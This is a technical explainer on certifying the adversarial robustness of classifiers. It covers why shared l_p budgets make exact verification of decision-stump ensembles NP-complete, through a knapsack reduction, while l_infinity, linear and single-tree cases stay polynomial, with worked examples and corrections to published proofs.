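# Why correlated feature perturbations make l_p robustness verification harder than l_infinity verification

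## What a robustness certificate states and how the norm limits the attacker

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a label. Small, well-chosen changes to the features can make a trained classifier return the wrong label, and researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. NIST, the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, meaning one that happens after training, and dates demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 (NIST, 2025). A robustness certificate is a proof, for one input only, that no change within a stated limit alters the label.

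The limit is usually a bound on a norm, which measures the size of the change. The norm determines what changes the attacker may make and affects how hard the proof is to find. The effect is strongest for tree ensembles, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Tree ensembles are common in finance, and *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have already demonstrated attacks on them.

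### Scores, norms and balls

A classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, computes a score F(x) and predicts the label that matches its sign. If the true label is y, the margin is yF(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. With more than two labels, the classifier computes a score for each, and the margin against a wrong label is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's.

A perturbation is the vector δ that the attacker adds to x, so δ_j is the change to feature j. For a finite p above zero, the l_p norm of δ is (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), where d is the number of features. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit is the l_infinity norm, which is the size of the largest single change. For p = 0, l_0 is the number of features that changed, regardless of how much.

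For p below 1, l_p is called a norm but is not a true one. A true norm obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. With p = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size 4. The l_0 count fails a different requirement, that doubling a change doubles its size, because doubling leaves the count the same. Certification can still use these measures because it needs only a well-defined set of permitted changes.

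The attacker may choose any input in the l_p ball centred on x, which is the set of all inputs whose difference from x has l_p norm at most ε. In two dimensions the l_infinity ball is a square, the l_2 ball is a disc and the l_1 ball is a diamond. For p between 0 and 1, the sides of the diamond curve inwards. The l_0 "ball" with ε = 1 is a cross, because the attacker may change either feature by any amount, but not both.

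Now take x = (0, 0) and ε = 1, and let the attacker try the change (0.8, 0.8).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.8, 0.8) | Most the second feature can move once the first has moved by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | largest single change | 0.8 | 1 |
| l_2 | Euclidean length | 1.13 | 0.6 |
| l_1 | total change | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| l_0 | number of changed features | 2 | 0 |

Only the l_infinity ball, the box, contains this change because, as the last column shows, it limits each feature separately to a change of at most 1. Under l_2, the squares of the changes must sum to at most 1, so a change of 0.8 in one feature uses 0.64 of that total and leaves 0.36, which allows a change of at most 0.6 in another. For any finite p above zero, the constraint is Σ|δ_j|^p ≤ ε^p, so all the features share one limit.

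In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write that an l_p limit correlates the perturbations on different features. They mean only that the features share one limit, so a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the rest. The perturbations are not random, and there is no correlation coefficient.

For the same ε, the l_p ball lies inside the l_infinity box. If the sum of the terms |δ_j|^p is at most ε^p, then so is each term, and every |δ_j| is at most ε. A certificate for the box therefore also covers every l_p ball of the same ε. A certificate for an l_p ball does not in general cover the box, because the corners of the box lie outside the ball, and in high dimension they lie far outside it. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, a corner has l_2 norm 28ε.

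The condition "at equal ε" matters because people rarely compare the norms that way. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour images with values scaled from 0 to 1. On these images, *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses an l_infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, while *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses an l_1 budget of 4. That budget is enough to move four colour values across their entire range, far outside the l_infinity box, so a certificate for the box does not cover such an attack.

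### Which attacker each norm describes

An l_infinity limit suits cases where every feature may be slightly off at once, such as sensor tolerances or a faint change to every pixel. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes l_infinity as a model of many tiny coordinate changes and l_2 as a cap on the overall Euclidean size of the change, but describes neither as a perfect model of human perception. An l_0 limit is more suitable when the attacker can reach only a few features but can set those freely, a case that Wang and colleagues say l_infinity handles poorly. They also cite evidence that a model robust under l_infinity can still be vulnerable to invisible changes in other norms.

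An l_1 bound fits an attacker limited by the total amount of change, counted equally across features. An l_1 certificate has to rule out changes spread thinly across many features as well as those concentrated in a few. Shirian and colleagues tested spread-out changes on image classifiers by adding a cap on each single change to three existing l_1 attacks. Across 18 settings with ordinarily trained models, caps of at most 32/255 kept a median 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. Results were more mixed for adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked examples. Values of p between 1 and 2 can also be useful. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that neither p = 1 nor p = 2 gave the best combination of sparsity and smoothness, and that the best p depended on the model and the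 dataset.

Tables of business or medical data need more care because their columns have different units. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) treats an l_infinity limit as a bound on the attacker's effort within each feature, and the l_0 count as a measure of how many kinds of effort the attacker must make. It divides each numerical change by the range of its feature before measuring it. This rescaling only sets the side lengths of the box under l_infinity, but under a shared budget it also sets how changes in different features compare, so someone has to decide how many years of age count as much as a thousand dollars of income.

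Even after rescaling, the ball can be a poor match for the inputs an attacker can submit. The literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) objects that l_p norms measure only numerical closeness on such data. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that an attack designed for images, run without constraints on network traffic data, wrote values as high as 247,739 into a field that should only mark one category. This objection is a bigger problem for attacks than for certificates, because a proof that covers impossible inputs still holds for the possible ones. The verifier will, however, sometimes fail to certify an input that no real attacker could exploit. It is worse if the ball leaves out changes the attacker can make, because the certificate then does not cover them.

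### Verification as a minimisation

Andriushchenko and Hein state the verification problem for l_infinity as a minimisation, and the same form serves for any norm:

G(x, y) = the minimum of yF(x + δ) over all δ with norm at most ε.

If G is positive, the correct label keeps a positive score everywhere in the ball, so the input is robust. If G is zero or negative, some permitted change defeats the classifier. With several labels, the same test must succeed against each wrong label.

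An attack searches for a δ that makes the margin negative, which would disprove robustness. If G is 0.2, every δ it tries gives a margin of 0.2 or more, so the attack fails. But an attack can also fail when G is −0.2, if it never tries a δ that makes the margin negative. The user sees the same result in both cases, so a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

A sound verifier never certifies an input that an attacker can defeat. It usually ensures this by computing a lower bound on G. If the bound is 0.1, the verifier certifies the input. If it is −0.1, the verifier must decline, even if the input is robust. A complete verifier is sound and also certifies every robust input, so it must always get the sign of G right. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives a verifier three possible answers: robustness proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A complete verifier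 with unlimited time never needs the third. In practice time is limited, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that hard cases for neural networks often cannot be solved within a reasonable computing budget.

The verified error is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or the verifier does not certify. The true robust error is at most the verified error and at least the error rate measured with attacks. A wide gap between these bounds may be due to a weak attack or a loose verifier, and the two rates alone are not enough to determine which.

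A certificate's reliability also depends on the code that computes it, because researchers prove soundness for an algorithm on paper and its implementation can still be unsound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that earlier implementations of one kind of certifier were unsound in ways that an attacker could exploit. Some relied on approximation routines that do not guarantee soundness.

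### Stumps, trees and ensembles

A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and returns one value if the feature is below it and another value otherwise. A decision tree chains such tests. The input starts at the root, each test sends it left or right, and the leaf it reaches holds the output. Each test restricts the range of only one feature, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, which may be unbounded on some sides. An ensemble combines many stumps or trees by adding their outputs to get the score F(x) or by counting their votes.

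A model with two stumps can be robust at an input under l_1 and l_2 but not under l_infinity, even with the same ε. The first stump tests feature 1 and the second tests feature 2. Each returns +1 when its feature is below 0.8 and −0.5 otherwise. At x = (0, 0) the score is 2, and the correct label is +1. Raising one feature to 0.8 lowers the score to 0.5, which is still positive, but raising both lowers it to −1. With ε = 1, the l_infinity box contains (0.8, 0.8), so the attacker can change the prediction. The l_2 disc and the l_1 diamond allow either feature to reach 0.8 but not both at once, so the input is robust under those norms.

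### What it means for checking to be hard

Computer scientists call a problem easy when some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. The class P contains the easy yes-or-no problems. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that is easy to check. The primer in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

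A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so many individual instances may still be quick to solve.

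Deciding whether an attack exists is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed perturbation δ by computing its norm and running the classifier on the perturbed input. A certificate proves that no attack exists. A complete verifier always determines whether an attack exists or not, so the hardness of finding attacks also applies to complete verification.

Some NP-complete problems can be solved in pseudo-polynomial time, which is polynomial in the size of the numbers in the input but not in the number of digits needed to write them. The knapsack problem is an example. Each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to choose items with the greatest total value within a weight limit. If the weights are whole numbers, a table with one entry for every weight up to the limit solves the problem in time proportional to the number of items times the limit. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 1,000,000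 adds only three digits but makes the table a thousand times as long.

An l_p attacker can be harder to verify against than an l_infinity attacker, even though it is weaker. The l_p ball is smaller than the l_infinity box of the same radius, so the minimum over the ball is never below the minimum over the box. But in the box, any combination of permitted single-feature changes is also permitted, so for a sum of stumps, a verifier can find the worst change to each feature separately and add up the damage. In the ball, those changes together may exceed the norm limit, and the verifier has to find the most damaging combination that stays within it. Two stumps give four combinations, and a hundred stumps on a hundred features give about 10^30. A faster method might not need to check them all, but Wang and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for stump ensembles for every finite p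 above zero, so a method that always solves it in polynomial time would mean that P equals NP.

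## Cases that can be certified exactly in polynomial time

For a stump ensemble under an l_infinity limit, a verifier can compute the worst margin exactly in little more time than it takes to sort the stumps' thresholds. This works because the attacker can change each feature without reducing how much the others can change. Linear classifiers and single decision trees remain easy to verify even when features share a budget, and so do stump ensembles when the limit is on the number of changed features, so a shared budget alone does not make verification hard.

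### Stump ensembles under l_infinity

Andriushchenko and Hein write a stump as w_l + w_r·1[x_j ≥ b], which equals w_l when feature j is below the threshold b and w_l + w_r otherwise. The score F is the sum of T such stumps, and the verifier must compute G, the smallest value of yF(x + δ) in the box.

The verifier starts by grouping the stumps by feature. The sum of all the stumps that test feature j depends on x_j alone, so call it g_j(x_j). The whole score is then g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d), and the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minima:

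min over the box of Σ_j y·g_j(x_j + δ_j) = Σ_j [ min over |δ_j| ≤ ε of y·g_j(x_j + δ_j) ]

The two sides are equal because, in a box, the attacker can make the worst change to every feature at once. For many other sets, the right-hand side is only a lower bound.

That leaves one small problem per feature. The function g_j changes only at its thresholds, so m stumps on the feature give it at most m + 1 constant pieces, and the verifier only has to check the pieces within ε of x_j. It sorts the thresholds in that interval, starts at the left end, adds y·w_r at each threshold it passes, and keeps the lowest running total.

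Suppose feature j has the value 0.5, ε is 0.2 and the correct label is +1. One stump adds 3 to the score when the feature is at least 0.4, and another subtracts 2 when it is at least 0.6. The running total starts at 0 at the left end of the interval, 0.3, rises to 3 at 0.4 and falls to 1 at 0.6. The total is 3 at the input and 0 at its lowest, so the attacker can reduce the score by 3 by moving the feature below 0.4. A verifier that treated the stumps separately would add a loss of 3 from the first to a loss of 2 from the second and get 5, although no value is both below 0.4 and at least 0.6.

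Andriushchenko and Hein found that, for ordinarily trained stumps on a diabetes dataset with ε = 0.05, the exact robust error was 54.5% and the stump-by-stump bound gave 56.5%. When they trained stumps on the exact worst-case loss, the gap was at most 0.7 percentage points on any of eight datasets. Grouping is therefore necessary for an exact answer, but the cruder bound is often close.

Sorting up to T thresholds takes O(T log T) time, and everything else is linear in T. A verifier that checks many inputs against the same model can sort once and reuse the order.

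With more than two labels, the margin against each wrong label is still a sum of stumps (2T of them if each label has T), so the same routine works for each margin.

The method also gives the exact radius at which an input stops being robust. As ε grows, G changes only when the box reaches another threshold, so G has at most T + 1 values. Andriushchenko and Hein try the candidate radii in ascending order until G is no longer positive, which takes O(T² log T) time in the worst case. Because G never increases as the box grows, a binary search over the same candidates would need only about log T evaluations of G.

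### What the split needs

Exchanging the minimum and the sum requires a score that is additive by feature (each term depends on only one feature) and a set of permitted changes that is a box.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how minimising each term separately can fail without additivity. A score is the sum of two terms, one that depends on features 1 and 2 and another that depends on features 2 and 3. Only feature 2 can change, and it is either 0 or 1. When it is 0, the first term is −2 and the second is 3. When it is 1, the values are swapped. The score is 1 either way, so the input is robust. But minimising each term separately gives −2 for both and a total of −4, because it sets feature 2 to 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

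The sum of the separate minima never exceeds the true minimum, so a verifier that uses it remains sound, but it is no longer complete because it rejects robust inputs such as this one. Ensembles of deeper trees have the same problem, since a tree of depth two can split on two features and another tree can split on one of them again.

The box in the second requirement does not have to be a cube, so each feature can have its own tolerance, and some can stay fixed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, point out that their methods for trees work for any box, and the same is true of the split for stumps. If every feature must also stay between 0 and 1, the permitted set is the overlap of two boxes, which is also a box.

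The split also works for models not built from stumps, such as neural additive models, which sum small neural networks that each read one feature. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses it to find the smallest set of features that guarantees the label when held at their current values. The method searches for the worst output of each small network separately, ranks the features by how much each can worsen the output, and then searches the ranking for how many of the top features must be fixed. On a breast-cancer dataset, this gave sets of 4 features on average in 36 seconds, while removing features one at a time in a fixed order gave sets of 16.6 in 635 seconds. The new method was slower on the FICO HELOC credit dataset, taking 318 seconds compared with 146.

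A neural network that takes one feature has no short list of thresholds to scan, so Bassan and colleagues call a neural-network verifier for each network. They also tried replacing each call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which was much faster. However, only 31% of the resulting sets on one credit dataset, and 25% on FICO HELOC, guaranteed the label. A function of one feature can have a narrow dip between samples, so a plot of each component cannot replace a proof.

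Their definitions allow any l_p ball, which could mislead someone who wants a certificate for l_1 or l_2. For a single feature, the l_p ball is the interval from −ε to ε whatever p is, so minimizing over each feature separately gives the same minima for every norm. However, the attacker is guaranteed to be able to reach all these minima at once only when the full perturbation set is a box.

### An example with four thresholds

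The following stump ensemble has one stump on each of four features. The input is 0 on every feature, the correct label is +1 and the score is 10.5. Raising a feature to its threshold lowers the score by the amount shown.

| Threshold | Change needed to reach it | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| A, on feature 1 | 0.6 | 7 |
| B, on feature 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C, on feature 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| D, on feature 4 | 0.9 | 3 |

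Under l_infinity, the attacker can reach every threshold within ε. With ε = 0.55, the attacker reaches B and C, which lowers the score by 10 to 0.5, so the input is robust. With ε = 0.6, the attacker also reaches A, and the score falls to −6.5. It falls further, to −9.5, at ε = 0.9. The smallest successful attack therefore has size 0.6, and the verifier finds this without considering combinations of thresholds.

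### Linear classifiers under any norm

A linear classifier computes F(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each feature x_j multiplied by its weight w_j. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and verification requires finding the most negative value this change can take. Andriushchenko and Hein note that closed-form solutions exist only for the simplest models, such as linear classifiers.

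The solution comes from Hölder's inequality, which holds for p ≥ 1:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The l_q norm is called the dual of the l_p norm. The dual of l_infinity is l_1, the dual of l_1 is l_infinity, and l_2 is its own dual. Since ‖δ‖_p is at most ε, the margin can fall by at most ε‖w‖_q. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) includes a proof that for every such pair of norms some perturbation attains the bound. The worst margin is therefore exactly

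G = yF(x) − ε‖w‖_q.

For l_infinity the last term is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the form that *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses. With weights (3, 4) and correct label +1, the three common norms give these results:

| Limit on the attacker | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Worst loss | Change that causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7ε | (−ε, −ε) |
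| l_2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 5ε | (−0.6ε, −0.8ε) |
| l_1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 4ε | (0, −ε) |

Under l_2 and l_1 the two features share a budget, just as they would for stumps, but the verifier still needs only one pass through the weights. This is because each unit of change to feature j can lower the classifier's score by |w_j|, however far the feature has already moved. The attacker's best choice under l_1 is to change only the feature with the largest weight, and under l_2 it is to divide the change in proportion to the weights. With stumps, a change affects the score only if it crosses a threshold. In the four-threshold example, raising feature 1 to 0.59 uses up budget but leaves the score at 10.5.

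For p below 1, Hölder's inequality no longer applies, but any perturbation in the l_p ball of radius ε also has an l_1 norm of at most ε. The loss therefore cannot exceed ε times the largest absolute weight, and changing only the feature with that weight achieves this maximum. For weights (3, 4), the maximum loss is again 4ε.

The formula also covers rescaled features. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) multiplies the perturbation by a matrix Ω before measuring it, and the worst loss becomes ε‖Ω⁻¹w‖_q. If Ω makes every change to the second feature count double, the weights (3, 4) act like (3, 2). The worst losses drop to 5ε under l_infinity, 3.61ε under l_2 and 3ε under l_1, and an l_1 attacker now does the most damage by changing the first feature. Interpreting such a certificate requires knowing the scaling as well as ε.

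None of these formulas accounts for limits on the feature values, so they may overestimate the worst loss if the perturbed input would leave the valid range.

The same calculation gives the worst training loss if the loss never increases as the margin grows, because the worst loss over the ball is then the loss at the smallest margin. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) uses this equality for perturbations in any l_p norm with p ≥ 1.

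### A single decision tree under any norm

A decision tree is easy to verify because it has only as many possible outputs as it has leaves, and the verifier can check them all. The split does not apply to it because a tree is not additive by feature.

Chen and colleagues compute the box of inputs that reach each leaf by walking down from the root, where every feature may take any value. Each test splits one feature's interval at a threshold. The left child keeps the values up to the threshold, and the right child keeps the values above it. The intervals at a leaf, one for each feature, define its box.

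The verifier then clips x to the box, which gives the smallest change that moves x into it. If x_j is already inside its interval, it stays where it is, and otherwise it moves to the nearer end. The norm of this change is the distance from x to the box. The verifier computes this distance for every leaf with a wrong label and certifies the input if the smallest one is greater than ε. Chen and colleagues did this for l_infinity, and Wang and colleagues showed that it works for every p from zero to infinity.

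Clipping works for all these norms because none of them gets smaller when a single |δ_j| grows. To enter the box, every feature outside its interval has to move at least as far as the nearer end, and moving further never helps. Once the attacker has chosen a leaf, clipping therefore gives a perturbation of minimum size under each of these norms, and the choice of norm only affects whether that perturbation is within the budget.

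Take a tree with two features and an input at (0, 0) with correct label +1. The root tests whether feature 1 exceeds 0.6. If it does not, the label is −1 only when feature 2 exceeds 0.9. If it does, the label is −1 as soon as feature 2 exceeds 0.5. There are two wrong leaves:

| Wrong leaf | Change needed | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | l_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 up to 0.6, feature 2 above 0.9 | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
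| feature 1 above 0.6, feature 2 above 0.5 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.78 | 1.1 | 2 |

The nearest wrong leaf is the second one under l_infinity and l_2, and the first one under l_1 and l_0. The norm changes the answer and the best attack, but the amount of computation is the same for all four norms.

Computing every box in full takes O(nd) time for a tree with n nodes and d features. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, reduce this to O(n) for all the norms they consider by extending Chen and colleagues' l_infinity method. Each test changes the interval of only one feature, so the verifier can keep a running distance and update one term. For l_2, it keeps the sum of squares. Going right at the root of the example tree makes the sum 0.36, and going right again adds 0.25, for a distance of √0.61, or about 0.78. If a deeper node then required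 feature 1 to exceed 0.8, the verifier would replace the 0.36 with 0.64. For l_infinity, it keeps the largest single change, and for l_0, the number of changed features.

Code that computes distances by clipping has to handle ties at the thresholds. In the example tree, an input with feature 1 at exactly 0.6 still goes left, so under l_infinity a budget of exactly 0.6 does not reach the second wrong leaf, but clipping gives a distance of 0.6. A verifier that counts that leaf as reachable is sound but rejects a robust input. Calzavara and colleagues add a very small amount to the distance whenever the feature has to move past an open end of the interval. Under l_0 the error can be a whole unit, because a feature that sits exactly on the threshold has to change but clipping leaves it where it is.

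The other detail is a slip in Chen and colleagues' pseudocode for the O(n) method, which initializes the smallest distance found so far to 0. That distance has to start at infinity, or the procedure returns 0 for every tree.

With several trees, the attacker has to reach one leaf in each tree with a single input, which is possible only if the boxes of those leaves overlap. The number of leaf combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so checking every leaf is no longer enough.

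### Stumps when the limit is on the number of features

Stump ensembles are also easy to verify under an l_0 limit of K, even though the features share a budget. Changing one feature leaves fewer changes for the rest, so the verifier cannot add up the worst loss from every feature. But each changed feature uses exactly one unit of the budget, so the verifier only needs to add up the K largest of these losses.

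Wang and colleagues compute, for each feature j, the largest loss the attacker can cause by changing that feature alone. Here a feature may move any distance, so the verifier scans every constant piece of g_j. It then sorts the features by loss and adds up the K largest losses. No other choice of K features can cause a larger total loss, because every feature uses the same amount of budget and those further down the list cause no greater loss.

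In the four-threshold example the losses are 7, 5, 5 and 3. With one change the attacker reaches A and leaves a score of 3.5, so the input is robust. With two changes the attacker also reaches B or C, and the score falls to −1.5. The distances 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 do not affect the result. They do for l_1 and l_2, where the attacker has to weigh each loss against the distance it requires, which is the knapsack problem.

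If the thresholds are already sorted, the method takes O(T + d log d) time, where the d log d term comes from sorting the features. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the formula for the value of g_j on each piece, because it reverses the outputs of the stumps as the paper defines them. It uses the left-hand output for stumps whose thresholds the input has passed and the right-hand output for the others.

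Wang and colleagues ran this verifier on ensembles of 20 stumps that they had trained to be robust under l_infinity, and verification took at most 0.012 seconds per input. The table gives the verified error when the attacker may change one feature, and the average number of features that can change without altering the prediction.

| Dataset | Verified error, one change | Average number of safe changes |
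|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.62% | 0.04 |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two kinds of shoe | 16.35% | 2.09 |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 5 | 4.50% | 3.33 |
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 26.43% | 1.22 |

Since the verifier is complete, these high errors reflect real attacks and not a loose bound. The two medical datasets have only 8 to 10 features, so a single stump can contribute much of the score, while the images have 784 pixels. For the breast-cancer ensemble, a complete verifier found an error of only 10.94% under l_1 with ε = 0.3. The attacker that is easy to verify against therefore did far more damage, so the difficulty of computing a certificate does not indicate how robust the model is.

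Sorting also works for other additive models, provided that the verifier can find the worst loss from each feature. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study the smallest number of features that must change to alter a prediction. If every feature takes one of a small fixed set of values, this problem can be solved in polynomial time for any type of component, since the verifier can try every value of each feature. It can also be solved in polynomial time when the components are splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces. The problem is NP-complete when the components are neural networks and the features are continuous. The difficulty then comes from finding the minimum of a neural network, even one with a single input, rather than from the shared budget.

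### Checking a new model

The first thing to check when deciding whether a new model has an exact polynomial-time certificate is whether its score is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. If it is, the verifier may be able to split the problem. Linear models, stump ensembles and neural additive models meet this condition, but stumps that compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold do not. With more than two labels, the condition applies to the difference between two scores.

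The permitted changes form a box when features have separate tolerances, valid ranges or fixed values. If a category takes up several columns, exactly one of which must be 1, the set is no longer a box, but the verifier can still treat those columns as a single feature and try each category in turn, as long as changing the category does not change the limits on the other features. The verifier must then minimise each term exactly, which is easy for a list of thresholds and may be hard for a neural network.

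When the perturbation set is not a box, exact certification can still take polynomial time if the verifier has an efficient way to find the attacker's best division of the perturbation budget among the features. For a linear score, the dual norm gives the worst-case change. For an additive score where changing any feature uses the same amount of the budget, the verifier can sort the features by how much each can change the score. If the score is not additive, the model may still divide the inputs into a small number of boxes that the verifier can check one by one, as a single decision tree does.

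A stump ensemble's score is additive under l_1 or l_2, but its thresholds take perturbations of different sizes to reach, and moving a feature part of the way to a threshold doesn't change the score. The sum of the separate minima is still a sound lower bound, equal to the l_infinity result for the same ε, but it can be far too low. In the four-threshold example with ε = 0.6, the bound is −6.5, but an l_1 attacker can reach only one threshold, so the true worst score is 3.5 and the input is robust.

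## Why a shared budget makes stump ensembles NP-complete

Under an l_1 or l_2 budget, finding the worst attack on a stump ensemble is a knapsack problem. Wang and colleagues proved that, conversely, any knapsack problem can be written as a stump ensemble with an input and a budget, for every finite p above zero. A fast complete verifier would therefore also solve knapsack problems quickly. Their short proof skips several details. Once these are repaired, the main result still holds, although for some values of p it is slightly weaker than the published theorem.

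### From knapsack to stumps

The yes-or-no form of the knapsack problem has T items. Item i has a cost c_i and a value v_i, both positive whole numbers. The question is whether some set of items has total cost at most M and total value at least V.

The reduction builds an ensemble with one feature and one stump per item. The input is 0 on every feature, and the correct label is +1.

| Knapsack | Stump ensemble |
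|---|---|
| item i | a stump on feature i |
| cost c_i | p-th power of the distance to the threshold, which lies at c_i^(1/p) |
| value v_i | drop in the score when feature i reaches the threshold |
| capacity M | ε^p |
| target V | score of V − 1/2 at the input |

To get the right starting score, each stump returns (V − 1/2)/T below its threshold, and v_i less than that at or above it.

Suppose a set S of items solves the knapsack problem. The attacker raises each feature in S exactly to its threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. This uses Σ c_i over S, which is at most M = ε^p, so the perturbation is in the ball. The score falls to V − 1/2 − Σ v_i, which is at most −1/2, so the attack succeeds.

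Now suppose some perturbation δ in the ball makes the score negative, and let S be the set of features that it moves to their thresholds or beyond. Each feature i in S moved at least c_i^(1/p) and used at least c_i of the budget, so the costs in S add up to at most M. Moving a feature the wrong way, or short of its threshold, uses budget without changing the score. Since the score is negative, the values in S must add up to more than V − 1/2, and because they are whole numbers, to at least V. The set S therefore solves the knapsack problem.

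An attack therefore exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. For p = 1, the thresholds are whole numbers and the translation takes polynomial time.

The half in the starting score fixes a problem in the proof by Wang and colleagues. They start the score at V, so a set worth exactly V brings it to 0, but their proof needs it below 0. They also let a stump switch only when the feature exceeds its threshold, but their attacker moves the feature exactly to the threshold, so the stump doesn't switch. This step is correct if stumps switch at the threshold itself, as in their general definition a few lines earlier. Such ties matter because the answer to a knapsack problem can depend on a single set that meets the capacity and the target exactly.

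### The four thresholds as a knapsack

With p = 1 and ε = 1, multiplying every distance by 10 makes attacking the four-threshold ensemble a knapsack problem with capacity 10. The score at the input is 10.5, so the attacker needs a total value of 11.

| Threshold | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 1.17 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

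An attacker who starts with the highest gain per unit of budget picks A, which leaves 4 units, and nothing else fits. The gain is 7 and the score is 3.5. B and C together use the whole budget and gain 10, which leaves a score of 0.5. A with either B or C would need 11 units, which is over the budget, and D leaves no room for anything else. No choice within the budget gains 11, so the input is robust.

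The greedy rule gives the right verdict here only by luck. If the score had started at 9.5, the target would have been 10, but the greedy attacker would still have stopped at 7. A verifier relying on that result would have certified an input that B and C defeat, so greedy search is not a sound verifier, though it is a reasonable attack.

The same ensemble becomes a different knapsack problem under each norm. With ε = 1 and p = 2, the budget is 1 and crossing each threshold uses up its squared distance: 0.36, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.81. A, B and C now fit within the budget, with a total of 0.86, and the score drops to −6.5. With p = 4, all four thresholds fit, with a total of 0.91, so the attacker can lower the score as much as under l_infinity.

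For any fixed ensemble whose reachable thresholds lie strictly inside the box, the same thing happens once p is large enough. The theorem still holds at p = 100 because the reduction chooses the thresholds based on p. Crossing a threshold uses half of an l_100 budget only if the threshold is 0.993ε from the input, so the hard ensembles for large p have many thresholds near the edge of the box, which an ordinary trained model need not have.

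### Thresholds that are not whole numbers

When p is 2, an item of size 5 needs a threshold at √5, which is irrational. The reduction must output thresholds with finitely many digits, so it has to round √5, and rounding may put a set of items that only just fits within the limit over it.

The cure is to leave room for the error. Costs are whole numbers, so a set either costs at most M or costs at least M + 1. The reduction therefore aims for a budget halfway between:

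- It chooses each threshold t_i so that t_i^p is less than 1/(4T) away from c_i.
- It chooses ε so that ε^p is at most 1/4 away from M + 1/2.

The total for any set of items is then wrong by less than 1/4. A set whose true total is at most M therefore uses less than M + 1/4 of the budget and fits, while a set whose true total is M + 1 or more uses more than M + 3/4 and does not fit.

For any fixed rational p, the number of digits in the thresholds t_i and in ε grows only polynomially with the length of the knapsack problem. The reduction drops items that cost more than M, since they are useless. For p ≥ 1, the slope of t^p up to M^(1/p) + 1 is at most p·2^(p−1)·M, so an error in t_i below 1/(4T·p·2^(p−1)·M) is small enough. This takes about log₂(TM) binary digits after the point, plus a constant that depends on p. For p below 1, the slope is at most 1 wherever t is at least 1, so rounding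 up with an error below 1/(4T) is enough. The thresholds have more digits before the point in this case, because c^(1/p) has about 1/p times as many digits as c. A similar estimate covers ε.

For the four items above and p = 2, rounding to two decimals is enough. The thresholds become 2.45, 2.24, 2.24 and 3, and ε becomes 3.24, so the budget ε² is 10.50. B and C together use 10.04 and fit, while A and B use 11.02 and do not. Without the extra half, ε would be √10, which rounds to 3.16, so the budget would be 9.99 and B and C would no longer fit.

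The extra half also makes the proof work whether the software switches a stump at its threshold or only above it. Any set that fits leaves some budget unused, so the attacker can move slightly past each threshold.

### Whether the attack question belongs to NP

NP-completeness also requires the attack question to belong to NP, and Wang and colleagues give no argument for that.

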